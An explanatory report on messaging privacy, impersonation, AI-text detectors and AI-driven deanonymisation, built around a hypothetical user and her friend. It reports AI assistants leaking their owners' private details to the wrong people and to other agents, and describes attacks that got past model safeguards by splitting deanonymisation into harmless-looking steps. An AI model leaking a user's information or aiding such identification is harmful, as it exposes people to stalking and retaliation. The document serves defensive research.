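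Questions about recent events need no preparation, and in tests by Shi and colleagues they exposed imitations more often than anything else did. The best subject is something Jonas and Hanne did together and neither has written about, such as what they ate on Sunday. If they arranged the meal by message, an intruder with access to her chats may know the answer, and so may her assistant. A wrong answer isn't conclusive either. Hanne may have forgotten, so several small questions are fairer than one hard one.

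People can also compare encryption keys to check that nobody is intercepting their chat. Signal and WhatsApp turn the two people's keys into a 60-digit number, which Signal calls a safety number and WhatsApp a security code. If Jonas and Hanne see the same digits, nobody is intercepting their messages by having given each of them a false key. They can read the digits to each other or scan a code when they meet. If someone later registers Hanne's account on another phone, the number changes, and the app can warn Jonas. But the number also changes when Hanne herself switches to a new phone, so many people learn to ignore the warning.

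A valid key shows Jonas which account or device sent a message, but not who wrote it. The impostor who posed as Marco Rubio on Signal would have had valid keys for the false account. An intruder with Hanne's unlocked phone uses her real keys. In Signal, a linked computer shares the phone's long-term key, so the safety number doesn't change if an intruder secretly links one. And if Hanne's AI assistant can send messages from her account, they carry the same proof of origin as her own, so Jonas can't use the key to tell which of them wrote a message.

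The checks should match what is at stake. If the sender asks whether Jonas is free on Saturday, he can just answer. If the sender asks for money, a login code or someone else's secret, it's worth calling Hanne to check. The call takes a few minutes, and she is unlikely to mind.

### Detecting AI-written messages

Jonas might also paste the message into a tool marketed as an AI-writing detector. Many such tools measure how well a language model predicts each word, average the results, and flag the text if the score passes a threshold. An average over ten words varies much more by chance than an average over 200, so a threshold that suits long texts can be badly wrong for a chat message.

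Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, worked out how large this effect should be. If people's average score stays the same at every length, the rate at which a detector wrongly flags human texts is:

false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(z × √(length ÷ original length))

Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value, and z is the value that gives the intended false-alarm rate at the original text length. For an intended rate of 1%, z is about 2.33. If the threshold gives that rate on texts of 200 tokens (words or parts of words), the rate rises to about 12% at 50 tokens and 30% at 10.

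They then tested real detectors on encyclopedia articles, news and product reviews. They set the threshold for Binoculars, a well-known detector, to flag 5% of human texts at 200 tokens. At 10 tokens, the same threshold flagged 29.4% of them. With two simpler detectors, average scores for human writing instead fell as the texts got shorter, so these detectors flagged few human texts but also missed almost all the AI texts.

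Setting a separate threshold for each text length corrects the false alarms, but short texts still contain too little evidence. With these thresholds, Binoculars flagged 10.5% of AI texts and 5.9% of human texts at 10 tokens. If Jonas thought there was a 10% chance that an AI had written the message, a flag would raise this only to about 16%. Even at 200 tokens, Binoculars caught just 59% of AI texts. Janga and Zhan suggest that detectors should say when a text is too short for a useful result, and that nobody should make a decision about a person based only on a detector's result for a short text.

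Other studies confirm that errors are common in short texts, though the rate depends heavily on the detector. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of human texts as AI-written. When they cut the texts to 50 words, the detector RADAR flagged 61% of the human texts. Fast-DetectGPT still flagged only 1% of them, but it caught only 32% of AI texts, down from 72%. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), wrongly flagged human texts were most often 34 words long.

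Shill and Nandi also found that inserting invisible characters into human-written texts can make them look AI-generated. One detector flagged 98% of the altered texts. Someone could use this to cast doubt on a message that Hanne really wrote. Removing the characters almost completely restored the detectors' accuracy, so a tool should remove them before checking a message.

Some detectors do much better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested commercial detectors on passages of under 50 words. Pangram wrongly flagged at most 2.5% of human passages in any category. GPTZero also wrongly flagged few human passages, but it missed up to 44% of AI passages in one category, apparently four out of nine. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested a detector for Kazakh. Fitting the detector's threshold to 50-word texts reduced false alarms to 1.3%, and it still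 caught 67.3% of AI texts. The paper recommends that tools report, with every score, the error rate for texts of that length.

None of these tests used private chats or imitations of a particular person. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, came closer. They had language models imitate real Telegram and Reddit users in real discussions, then measured how often detectors gave an AI message a higher score than a human one. Guessing would achieve 50%. The table gives the results for single messages:

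| Detector | All messages | Messages of up to 50 characters |
|---|---|---|
| Existing detectors | 60–70% | 58–63% |
| Best detector trained on such imitations | 97% | 92% |

The trained detector had an advantage because it was trained on text from the same models that wrote the test messages. On posts by real AI-run Twitter accounts, the trained detectors scored only about 72% for single messages, though one reached about 97% when its scores were averaged over 20 messages per account. But those accounts had posted messages revealing that they were bots, so they were probably easier to catch than a careful impostor. The imitations also became harder to detect when the model had data on how the user behaved in similar discussions, as a model with Jonas's exported chat would.

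A messaging service could therefore use such a detector to flag suspicious accounts for human review. Jonas, however, has only one message and can't wait for another 19. Even a perfect detector wouldn't tell him whether the request came from Hanne, because she may have used an AI to tidy up a genuine request, and a human impostor would pass the test.

### Proving that a person is present

If software can't reliably recognise AI writing, services could ask for proof that an account belongs to a person. A passport would prove this, but it would also reveal tidewrack's name. Several proposals try to provide the proof without revealing the name. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) describes such a system for websites, based on the digital identity wallet that every EU country must offer its residents.

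Hanne's wallet would hold identity data issued by the state. She would show this once to an approved organisation, the issuer, which would check it and sign a limited number of digital tokens for her. The issuer would use a blind signature, which is like signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The signature reaches the token inside, but the issuer never sees the token and can't recognise it later. When a site asked for proof, Hanne's browser would send one token. The site could verify the signature and would learn only that a trusted issuer had checked a person.

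The token limit is meant to stop one person from posing as many. If each issuer gives a person three tokens a week and a site accepts two issuers, nobody can appear there as more than six visitors in a week. The limit isn't secure yet, because the current wallet design lets a user create several pseudonyms with the same issuer and collect tokens for each.

Other proposals differ mainly in how they establish that someone is a person. World says it has verified about 18 million people, but its method requires them to let a private company scan their irises. Some designs rely on an existing account or phone number, which an attacker can get about as cheaply as anyone else. "Personhood credentials" are a more general idea, in which a trusted issuer gives each person one credential. Porcelli notes that nobody has deployed them.

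The most basic objection is that a token can't distinguish a person from that person's software. Porcelli accepts this and deliberately allows people to let a program use their tokens. So a token wouldn't show whether Hanne or her assistant wrote a message.

People can also rent out their credentials. Idena, an earlier system, verified people through tests they all took at the same time. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of its accounts, and some of these entities paid participants for access to their keys. Porcelli also cites a marketplace where AI agents hire people for tasks that include credential fraud, at a median price of $25. A limit on tokens reduces how much each person can sell but doesn't stop people from selling.

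Porcelli's system would also exclude people without an EU wallet or a suitable device. The state would gain the power to stop someone from getting new tokens by revoking their identity data, although tokens they already had would work until they expired. A state with access to the issuer's records could see who had collected tokens and when, but not where they used them. If someone collected a token just before visiting a site, the issuer and the site could compare times and narrow down who the visitor was. To counter this, Porcelli proposes that users collect tokens in advance.

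None of this would help Jonas much, since an impostor is usually a person too and could present a valid token. He needs to know which person is writing, and these systems are designed to hide that. They suit the swimming group better, where tidewrack could show, without giving her name, that she isn't one of a thousand automated accounts. But a group also needs to recognise returning members and exclude those who misbehave, which single-use tokens don't allow. In the long term, Porcelli proposes a separate pseudonym for each site, which the user's software would derive from their identity data without revealing that data. The pseudonym would change after a set period, so the group could exclude someone only until then. The wallet specifications don't yet support such pseudonyms.

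## What users can change in their writing and accounts

Hanne can't stop a stranger from running an agent on tidewrack's posts, but she can leave less for it to find. Each change removes only one kind of trace, so deleting a mention of the greyhound does nothing about her spelling. Personal details like the greyhound are more urgent than style, because agents have had the most success with them and they take less effort to hide.

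### Fewer personal details

In the invented figures for tidewrack, one health worker in forty handles medicines, and one in twenty-five of those trained abroad. If she had never mentioned that she handles medicines or that she trained abroad, 1,000 times as many people would fit the rest of her description. The drawback is that other swimmers can't sympathise with her about a job she never talks about.

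Removing only names protects people much less. Wen and Li tested several protections on 143 of their simulated interviews, chosen because at least one AI model had already identified the interviewee. The table shows the average share of interviewees named across 12 set-ups of various models.

| Protection | Share of text changed | Interviewees named |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Mask names of people, places and organisations | 0.42% | 62.0% |
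| Paraphrase the identifying passages | 0.91% | 48.4% |
| Mask names, then paraphrase | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Remove the identifying passages | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Replace true details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |
| Tell the attacking model not to identify anyone | 0% | 21.6% |

With names masked, at least one of the 12 set-ups still identified the interviewee in 85.3% of the interviews. A job, a project and a span of years can together identify one person without a name. Wen and Li trained a small model to find passages with such details, using records of what the attackers had searched for. Removing the passages the model found worked far better than masking names, although it changed less than 3% of the text.

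False details worked about as well, and stopped every attacker on 44 of the 143 interviews. But some models flagged the contradictions, attributed them to transcription errors and kept the right candidate. Hanne would also have to remember for years that tidewrack owns a whippet, and lie about it to people she likes. Wen and Li also point out that sending an attacker to an unrelated person shifts the harm to that person.

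The last row of the table doesn't help Hanne, because the attacker decides what to tell the model. It also overstates how well the models protected people's identities. When they withheld a name, they still described the person's distinguishing details in 58% of cases, and in 37% they had come across the name while searching.

People often don't know which details give them away, so researchers have built AI anonymisers that look for them. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* presents one called AURA. A model with web search first lists facts that could identify the writer, and AURA blanks out the passages that reveal them. A model then writes several replacements. AURA chooses the version that reveals least or, if two are equally safe, the one that preserves more useful information. For example, "I check the drug charts on ward four" might become "I do some of the routine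 checks at work".

The researchers tested AURA and other methods on the 53 real interviews whose speakers an agent had apparently identified. The table gives a range because they used three attacking models. "Information kept" is the share of links between a speaker's background and their remarks that another model could still recover.

| Method | Speakers identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
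|---|---|---|
| Software that removes names | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One AI rewrite, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One AI rewrite, short instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Earlier anonymiser that rewrites repeatedly | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Partly random word replacement, strongest setting | 0 | 0% |

The detailed instructions protected people less than the short ones, probably because they also listed what to preserve. So a user who asks a chatbot to "anonymise this but keep everything important" may get back text nearly as revealing as the original.

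Tidewrack's posts would be harder to anonymise than an interview, because each post may look harmless until the tool compares it with everything else she had revealed over three years. People also can't count on a publisher to anonymise their words for them. Li notes that the interviewer in Anthropic's study assured workers that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them, and Anthropic then released the transcripts.

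### Separate accounts and contacts

Hanne already keeps two accounts. Lermen and colleagues linked such accounts through their content alone, but keeping them separate still helps against observers who rely on a shared phone number, photo or set of contacts. The Tidewrack account should have its own username and picture, and the app shouldn't have access to Hanne's address book. Hanne should avoid using Tidewrack to join small groups that her named account also belongs to. She can also write non-urgent posts after a night shift and send them the next afternoon, so that her posting times reveal less about her.

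There are no good figures for how much these steps achieve together, but each removes a link that researchers have used or proposed using. They can be expensive, since only a second phone keeps software on the first from seeing both accounts. Even then, the accounts can be linked if Hanne uses both to write to the same four friends. She also can't check everything a service exposes, such as the encryption keys that once linked people's old and new WhatsApp numbers.

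Starting a new account under a new name helps only if the user talks about different things there. If they join the same swimming group and soon mention the same retired greyhound, the other members won't need software to recognize them.

### Shorter retention

An author is easier to identify from many messages than from one. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer, 2026) cites a Reddit test in which a program placed the right author among its top eight candidates 2% of the time with one comment and 93% of the time with 16. In the paper's own test with 250 Reddit users, eight posts were enough to place the right author in the top eight every time.

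These tests counted posts rather than days, so they are only indirect evidence about disappearing messages. But they suggest that cutting tidewrack's history from 1,000 posts to 100 would do little to hide her style. Deleting the five posts that mention her training or her dog could help much more, at least against someone who hasn't seen them yet. She could start with her introduction to the group, which is probably her most revealing post.

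A time limit on messages in her chat with Jonas mainly protects her against imitation. If she writes him 500 messages in two months, a one-week limit leaves about 60 for someone who later steals his phone. Any copies made earlier would remain. She and Jonas would also lose the record of a long friendship, which many people would be unwilling to give up.

### Changing style by hand or by translation

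Style obfuscation means rewriting a text so that its author is harder to recognise, and people can do it themselves. *A Survey of Relevant Text Mining Technology* (2022) describes a collection of ordinary and deliberately disguised texts by 45 people. With 40 authors to choose from, the precision of attribution fell from over 80% to under 10% when the test included disguised texts, and to below 5% when people imitated another writer instead. However, another program correctly attributed five out of six deceptive documents from the same collection, so the result depends on which program the observer uses.

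*Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019) warns that disguising a text by hand is slow and laborious. The effort may be acceptable for one anonymous letter, but Hanne would have to disguise her chat messages several times a day, often on a phone, and a few careless messages could undo the disguise. People also tend to change only the habits they notice, such as using emoji, and miss others, such as how often they write "but".

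Round-trip translation is less work. Software translates a text into another language and back, sometimes through several languages. *Avengers Ensemble! Improving Transferability of Authorship Obfuscation* (2021) gives the example of English to German to French to English. This seems to be a weak disguise. *Occluded Oculus* (2026) tested four techniques on Eric Hughes's *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto*. Translation hid the author least, and the translated text remained very close to one of Hughes's own texts. That is only one test text, but the result is plausible because a good translation keeps the order of the ideas and much of the sentence structure.

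### Rewriting with AI

AI rewriting can have a much larger effect, even when nobody intends it as a disguise. In *The Assistant Erased You*, Malik and Awan (2026) asked a small language model to make texts clearer and more professional. They then measured how often LUAR, the authorship embedding, still matched the rewritten texts to the right author when it had been given only unaltered examples of each person's writing.

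| Texts | Possible authors | Correct before rewriting | Correct after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 50 | 81.5% | 15.0% |
| Work emails | 20 | 71.3% | 18.8% |
| News articles | 25 | 71.0% | 70.0% |

Each journalist regularly wrote about the same subject, which still identified them after their style had changed. A second program, which counted short sequences of characters and words, still recognised 42.5% of the rewritten blog posts. Correcting only grammar and spelling had a far smaller effect than rewriting, so using a spellchecker doesn't hide who wrote a text. When asked to preserve the author's voice, the model still kept little of what LUAR uses to recognise authors.

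A tool can also suppress a person's particular writing habits. In *I Am No One*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) had a model read five texts by each author and describe their sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation. The model then rewrote other texts by that author to suppress those habits. With ten bloggers, the F1 score for identifying the author fell from 0.66 to 0.26, and with nine reviewers it fell from 0.77 to 0.21. Asking the model for a neutral style worked about as well, with scores of 0.24 and 0.23. The choice of model mattered more. With a second small model, the scores fell only to nearly 0.5.

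Desai and colleagues tested rewriting as a defence against models that recognise people from a single text. They had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to make each author's style less identifiable while keeping the meaning, then asked Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 who had written each one. Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 16.8% to 10.4% on Reddit comments, but only from 34.7% to 31.4% on research papers. On a set of private peer reviews, the two models' accuracy fell from about 41% to 15%.

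Rewriting protected well-known authors least. Opus 5.5 had identified who wrote 32 out of 34 stories by people very familiar to it, and it still identified an average of 27.5 after rewriting. Hanne is better placed, because her writing is unlikely to be already familiar to a model. Desai and colleagues didn't try their strongest model, Claude Fable 5.2, on the rewritten texts, so these figures may understate how often writers can still be identified.

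### Whether sameness makes people anonymous

If many people let AI polish their messages, their writing may become more alike. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had three language models rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT's release. The variance in writing complexity fell by 21–50%, depending on the texts and the model, while the meaning stayed much the same. Variance is a squared measure, so the typical spread between texts shrank by about 11–29%.

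This could help hide an author. Hanne's "tmrw" had a likelihood ratio of 20 only because few other people write it. If everyone's assistant changes it to "tomorrow", the ratio falls to 1 and the word no longer helps to identify her.

But Sourati and colleagues didn't measure anonymity, which would have required trying to match the rewritten texts to their authors. People can remain just as easy to tell apart when the differences between their writing shrink. Suppose one person's sentences average 10 words and another's average 20, and each person's texts typically vary by 5 words around their own average. If an assistant halves both the gap between the averages and the variation within each person's texts, the gap falls to 5 words and the variation to 2.5. The gap is still twice the variation, so the two people are as easy to distinguish by sentence length as before.

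They did test whether software could infer writers' traits, and rewriting made this only moderately harder. The F1 score for gender fell from 0.694 to 0.623, compared with 0.495 for guessing. Rewriting also made the software more likely to mistake writers for older, male or politically liberal people. An observer might therefore form a mistaken profile of tidewrack, which would protect her only if nobody acted on it.

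*No Innocence in Styling* (Soumik, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) found that rewriting tools in consumer products made it harder for software to infer a writer's emotions, but also harder to detect misinformation. The paper did not report whether the tools hid the writer's identity.

### How a disguise fails

**Rewriting tools keep personal details.** They are supposed to preserve a text's meaning, which includes details such as the greyhound. This is why the topics the journalists wrote about gave them away. For the same reason, disguising her style will do little to protect Hanne until she has dealt with her personal details.

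**Hanne may rewrite the wrong account.** Malik and Awan's figures for blogs and emails apply when only one side of the comparison is rewritten. If Hanne uses an assistant to rewrite only her work messages, tidewrack's posts become harder to match with those messages, but no harder to match with her chat with Jonas. Tidewrack is the account to rewrite, because every comparison that could expose her involves it. Its posts from the past three years, and any new ones she forgets to rewrite, still show her usual style.

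**The new style can become a marker.** In a group full of "sooo cold today!!", a member who always writes in polished sentences stands out. Ma and colleagues tested this kind of risk by splitting each account's rewritten posts into two sets and trying to match them. With 250 bloggers and 16 posts in each set, the right account was among the top eight matches 94.0% of the time after one rewriting method and 83.6% after another. Random guessing would succeed 3.2% of the time. If Hanne used the same tool for two pseudonyms, her rewritten posts could link them.

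Their own method generates several versions of every post, then chooses a combination that makes the two halves of an account's history less like each other and more like other people's accounts. This lowered the figure to 61.4%, which is still high. The researchers also warn that text designed to blend in may look like another real person's writing.

An observer who suspects that a writer used a particular rewriting tool can also adapt to it. When Khan and colleagues trained their attacking program on rewritten reviews, its F1 score rose from 0.21 to 0.35, still less than half its score on the original reviews.

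**The tool may send the original elsewhere.** A cloud service that rewrites tidewrack's posts receives the original text, usually from an account in Hanne's name. In an early run, Desai and colleagues saw a coding assistant attribute a text by quoting the logged-in user's email address. It isn't always obvious where a tool processes text. *Evaluating Apple Intelligence's Writing Tools for Privacy* (2025) explains that Apple's system handles basic tasks on the device but sends more complicated ones to larger models on Apple's servers. Malik and Awan, and Khan and colleagues, used rewriting models small enough to run on an ordinary laptop. AURA is harder to keep private because it searches the web for clues about the writer.

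**Deleting old posts may not be enough.** Deleting a post doesn't delete copies that strangers have saved or remove it from a model trained on it. Such a model may also be able to imitate the user's writing. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only a username and a forum and asked for two comments in that user's style. The model later attributed at least one of the imitations to the right user for 45% of the 166 accounts that it knew and had recognised from real comments. No human readers judged the imitations, so they may not fool anyone who knows the person.

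### A plan for Hanne

Hanne most wants to keep out her manager and anyone who might write to Jonas in her name. The table lists what she can do about them and the other observers.

| Measure | Whom it stops or hinders | Who can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop mentioning medicines, training and shifts as tidewrack, and delete the posts that do | Strangers' agents and new members of the group, including colleagues | Anyone who remembers or copied the posts |
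| Give tidewrack her own username and picture, and share no address book | Strangers and colleagues who look up her number or photo | The service, which sees her device and internet address |
| Keep her two accounts out of the same small groups | Members who compare membership lists | The service |
| Use mobile data instead of the hospital wifi | The operator of that wifi | Her mobile provider |
| Keep tidewrack on a second phone | Software on her main phone | Software on the second phone |
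| Connect no AI assistant to both accounts | The assistant's provider | Other people's assistants |
| Set a time limit on messages with Jonas, and ask him to encrypt his backup | Thieves and intruders who arrive later | Jonas, and any software that reads his chats |
| Rewrite tidewrack's longer posts on her own computer | Colleagues who compare her style with her work messages | Anyone who recognises the details |

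The first measure protects her from her manager better than any other. A colleague in both groups has few people to choose between, and may identify her from a complaint about last Tuesday's night shift without comparing writing styles. She would get less sympathy from the other swimmers, though she could still complain about being tired. The second phone is probably excessive for someone who only wants to hide a low opinion of her manager, but it might be reasonable for someone hiding from a violent former partner.

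Users can leave rewriting posts with an AI assistant until last, and do it only for posts long enough to reveal much about their style. Polishing a short message such as "lovely and flat today, who's in?" would only make the writer sound odd.

Users are better off not disguising their writing style with contacts who already know who they are. A contact who is familiar with a user's habits, such as writing in half-sentences, has some chance of noticing an impostor. If an AI assistant polished every message the user sent that contact, a stranger using the same assistant could imitate the user much more easily.

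## What messaging services, AI developers and lawmakers can do

Hanne can delete her posts about night shifts, but she can't control how many accounts a stranger looks up, what Jonas's assistant stores, or which requests an AI model refuses. These depend on companies and governments. The table lists the main measures they can take.

| Measure | What it blocks | Who must act | In use | Main weakness |
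|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on lookups and bulk reading | Mass collection by strangers | Services | Yes, for WhatsApp lookups | Barely affects someone with one target |
| Usernames instead of numbers | Tracing a person by phone number | Services | On Signal, and arriving on WhatsApp | People reuse the same name elsewhere |
| Hiding the sender | A server's record of who writes to whom | Services | On Signal | Timing can still reveal pairs |
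| Short retention | Later leaks and court orders | Services | On Signal | Members keep copies |
| Labels on agents | Mistaking an agent for a person | Services and agent makers | For official bots | Agents can use a person's own account |
| Sealed server hardware | The operator reading what an AI processes | Services | On WhatsApp | Users must still trust several companies |
| Limits on an assistant's access and memory | Facts moving from one chat to another | Assistant makers | Partly | The assistant becomes less useful |
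| Refusals and monitoring | Identification with commercial models | AI developers | Yes | The steps can look harmless |
| Data protection law | Identification by organisations | Lawmakers and regulators | In the EU | Hard to enforce against individuals |

### Limits on lookups and bulk reading

Gegenhuber and colleagues explain that WhatsApp now estimates how many different accounts each user has looked up since joining. A simple cap on requests would have been a poor response to the mass lookup that found 3.5 billion WhatsApp accounts, because ordinary phones check the same contacts repeatedly. Under the new method, checking the same 300 friends every day keeps a user's count at 300, but a scraper's count rises as it looks up new accounts.

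WhatsApp can estimate how many different numbers a user has looked up without keeping a list of them. One method gives each user a row of switches, all initially off. A formula converts each number the user looks up into the position of one switch, which the service turns on. Looking up the same number again changes nothing because its switch is already on, so the share of switches that are on roughly indicates how many different numbers the user has checked.

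The researchers tested 63 billion numbers with five accounts. Under a hypothetical lifetime limit of 100,000 different numbers per account, they would have needed 630,000 accounts. A criminal group might still try, but it would cost far more.

Better cryptography alone would not have stopped them. A technique called private set intersection lets a phone and a service find out which numbers they both hold without the phone revealing the rest of its address book. This protects Hanne's contacts from the service. But a scraper can keep submitting new batches of made-up numbers, so the service still has to limit the number and size of the batches.

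For written posts, Lermen and colleagues suggest similar limits on automated access and bulk exports, and better detection of scraping. Telegram already lets a group's administrators hide earlier messages from new members. These measures hinder someone collecting millions of messages from hundreds of groups. They do much less against a jealous acquaintance in the group, who could scroll through tidewrack's thousand posts in an afternoon.

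Regulators can also punish services for weak limits. Ireland's data protection authority imposed a €265 million fine for inadequate safeguards after Facebook data was scraped. That data still connects many phone numbers to names.

### Usernames and hidden senders

WhatsApp users could start reserving usernames in June. According to Meta's *It's Time to Reserve Your WhatsApp Username* (2026), there is no directory to browse, so a stranger must know the exact name. Users can also set a key that new contacts need to message them. Ubergizmo's *WhatsApp Introduces Usernames And Phone Number Privacy* (2026) reports that by 9 November some Android testers could choose who sees their number. The default is "Nobody", but people who have already saved the number can still see it.

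The feature could also create new links between a person's accounts. Meta lets people claim the username they already have on Instagram or Facebook, mainly to benefit creators and businesses. A private user who does this connects their own accounts, so no AI agent is needed to match them. Which?'s *WhatsApp usernames* warns that scammers could exploit usernames too. An unfamiliar number might have made Jonas suspicious of "Hanne's new phone", but if he saw only a plausible username, he would have no number to compare.

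Usernames hide a number from other users, while Signal's Sealed Sender is meant to hide the sender from Signal itself. It puts the sender's identity inside the encrypted part of the message, so the server can read only where to deliver it. However, the server can observe who receives messages and when. Suppose Jonas's phone receives a message and automatically returns a receipt, which reaches Hanne's phone a second later. Thousands of other phones receive something in that second, but hardly any of them will also do so after each of the next ten messages Jonas receives, so the server could infer that Hanne is probably the sender.

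*Poster* (Brigham and Hopper, 2023) extended an earlier attack of this kind from pairs of people to groups. Signal keeps very few records, so an attacker would probably have to watch its servers as messages pass through.

Another messenger, Session, goes further by offering accounts that need no phone number and sending messages by onion routing (Jefferys, Shishmarev and Harman, *Session*, 2020). The phone wraps each message in several layers of encryption, and each server removes one layer, which reveals only the next stop. *Express* (2019) warns that traffic analysis can defeat Tor, the best-known onion-routing network, if an attacker controls certain key points. Researchers have built systems with stronger guarantees, but *Express*, for example, is mainly for whistleblowers.

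A simpler measure is for services to keep data only briefly, because they can't leak or hand over what they have deleted. This is why Signal could give a grand jury only two dates for an account. But a service can't delete the copies on members' phones, and it may delete evidence that a victim of harassment needs a month later.

### Labels for agents

Telegram labels official bots, and the agents that WhatsApp is testing have their own chats. These measures don't cover agents like Liv, which joined groups through an ordinary phone number, or an assistant that writes from Hanne's own account. Because Hanne and her assistant share an account, a label on each message would work better than one on the account. Jonas could then see which messages she had written.

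But software used to deceive people would not add the label. If people got used to seeing the label, they might take an unlabelled message as proof that a person wrote it, which would help an impostor. Proof-of-human credentials could mislead people in a similar way, since their holders can let software use them.

### How Private Processing works

Language models that write good summaries are usually too large for a phone, so when Jonas asks WhatsApp to summarise an unread group chat, the text has to go to a server that can read it. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), which the company last updated in October 2026, sets out how the server is supposed to do this without letting Meta see the text:

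1. Jonas asks for the summary. His phone obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that the request comes from a genuine WhatsApp app without showing whose it is.
2. The phone connects through a relay that another company, Fastly, operates. The relay sees Jonas's internet address but can't read the request. Meta gets the request without the address, so it can't steer Jonas to a machine it has tampered with.
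3. Before sending any messages, the phone checks the machine. The machine's processor signs a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, and the phone looks for that fingerprint in a log kept by a third company, Cloudflare. If the check fails, the phone sends nothing.
4. The phone and the machine agree on a temporary key that Meta doesn't have. The machine decrypts the messages in a sealed part of its memory, which the rest of the computer can't read.
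5. Language models write the summary. The machine encrypts it, returns it to the phone and keeps no copy of the messages.

The third step, called attestation, matters most. Without it, Jonas would have only Meta's word that the machine was running the promised software.

Meta hired two security firms to look for flaws. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) describes NCC Group's review, which took 115 person-days and produced 21 findings. One was that Meta supplied the keys phones used to encrypt their requests, so it could have recognised one person's requests by giving that person a different key from everyone else. Meta fixed this and 15 other problems. The remaining five were low-risk or informational.

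The other firm found 28 problems, eight of them serious. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that the machine loaded some of its settings after the processor had taken the fingerprint. A malicious Meta employee could have used those settings to run extra code that copied every message, and Jonas's phone would still have accepted the machine as genuine.

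Another flaw was that the signed report contained nothing to show that it was recent, so an attacker who broke into one machine once could have reused its report indefinitely on a fake server. Meta now ties each report to a single connection. Before launch, it fully resolved 16 of the 28 problems, partly resolved four and left eight minor ones unresolved.

Outsiders found these flaws before launch, which is reassuring, but Bakos Lang and colleagues conclude that users must still trust Meta not to hide malicious behaviour in software it hasn't published, and not to collude with Fastly or Cloudflare. Trail of Bits adds that outsiders can't yet fully rebuild the software to check that it matches its fingerprint. Meta also acknowledges hardware limits. For instance, the memory of its graphics processors is not encrypted, although an attacker would need physical access and considerable skill to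 exploit that.

Both reviews took place in 2025, when the system summarised text messages. Meta's current description also covers calls, media and web searches. If an AI feature needs recent information, a model inside the sealed machine writes a search query. The query goes to Meta and then to a search company in readable form. Meta doesn't attach the user's identity, allows at most five queries of 100 characters per request, and lets users see the queries or turn searching off.

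Yet a short query without a name can still contain the kind of details that identify Hanne. For example, "physiotherapy for retired racing greyhound open after hospital night shift" is only 74 characters long.

### Permissions, memories and approval

Even with perfect hardware, an assistant could reveal information to the wrong person. More than a third of the agents that Luo and colleagues studied revealed information about their owners in public posts, with no intruder involved. Assistant makers could reduce these leaks by controlling what the assistant reads, what it remembers in each setting, and what it sends.

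**Permission for each conversation** would let an assistant read only the chats its user had chosen. WhatsApp's nearest equivalent is Advanced Chat Privacy, which Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) presents as the way to keep AI features out of the most sensitive chats. But people easily misunderstand it. In June, ntv's *Nein, Meta-KI kann nicht auf Whatsapp-Gruppenchats zugreifen* (2026) refuted a chain letter claiming that Meta's AI would gain access to all private chats unless group administrators switched the setting on by Saturday.

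A safer default would keep the assistant out until someone let it in, and would notify the other members when that happened. This would protect Hanne only from assistants that work through WhatsApp's own features, because software that reads Jonas's phone screen could bypass the setting.

**Separate memories** would have prevented Hanne's assistant from telling her manager about the job interview. The assistant could store each note with the chat it came from. Ordinary software could then withhold notes from the chat with Jonas when the model writes in the work chat, so the model couldn't leak them there. This is more dependable than asking the model to be discreet, which did not reliably work in the tests by Wang and Jiang.

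However, an assistant without the note might agree to cover the shift on the 14th. A calendar entry marking Hanne as "busy" that morning, without the reason, would be enough to prevent this.

Separation also fails if the parts can exchange information freely. In the same tests, agents serving one user leaked more when passing information to each other than in group chats, so something other than the models has to control what the agents share.

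**Approval before sending** would have let Hanne delete the words about the interview. But if the assistant asks her to approve 40 messages a day, she will soon do it without reading them. It could ask only when a draft uses information from another chat or goes to someone new. She would also need to see which private fact the draft revealed, because it is easy to miss in a long, polite message.

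Approving an agent's messages doesn't control what it reveals through its actions on websites. The high leak rates in recent tests came mostly from agents that acted without asking, so they suggest approval might be worthwhile but don't measure how much it would help.

### Refusals and monitoring

AI developers can forbid deanonymisation, train their models to refuse it, and watch for customers who attempt it. OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025, for example, bans profiling people or aggregating their private information without authorisation. In Wen and Li's tests, telling the attacking models not to identify anyone protected more interviewees than any change to the text did. An attacker wouldn't add that instruction, but a developer could build it in.

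Lermen and colleagues doubt that developers can block such attacks, because the attacks rely on summarising, searching and ranking texts, which people ask models to do every day for good reasons. A recruiter, for example, might use a model to compare 200 CVs with a job description. Li's earlier attack on the scientists' interviews also got past a model's safeguards because each step looked harmless on its own.

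A developer can see more than one step of an agent's work, so it can distinguish an ordinary request to summarise one forum user's posts from an attempt to summarise 5,000 strangers' posts and rank them against a hospital's staff list. If the agent searches the web, the developer can also check whether its final answer names a private person from an anonymous description. Even an imperfect defence helps. These attacks are worrying largely because they are cheap, and an attacker who has to split the work among several companies or use a weaker model will pay more and find fewer people.

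This reply is convincing for attacks on thousands of people. It is weaker for a stalker with one target, because the stalker doesn't make an unusual number of requests. It doesn't work for models that people run on their own computers, and some of these models can name people without searching the web.

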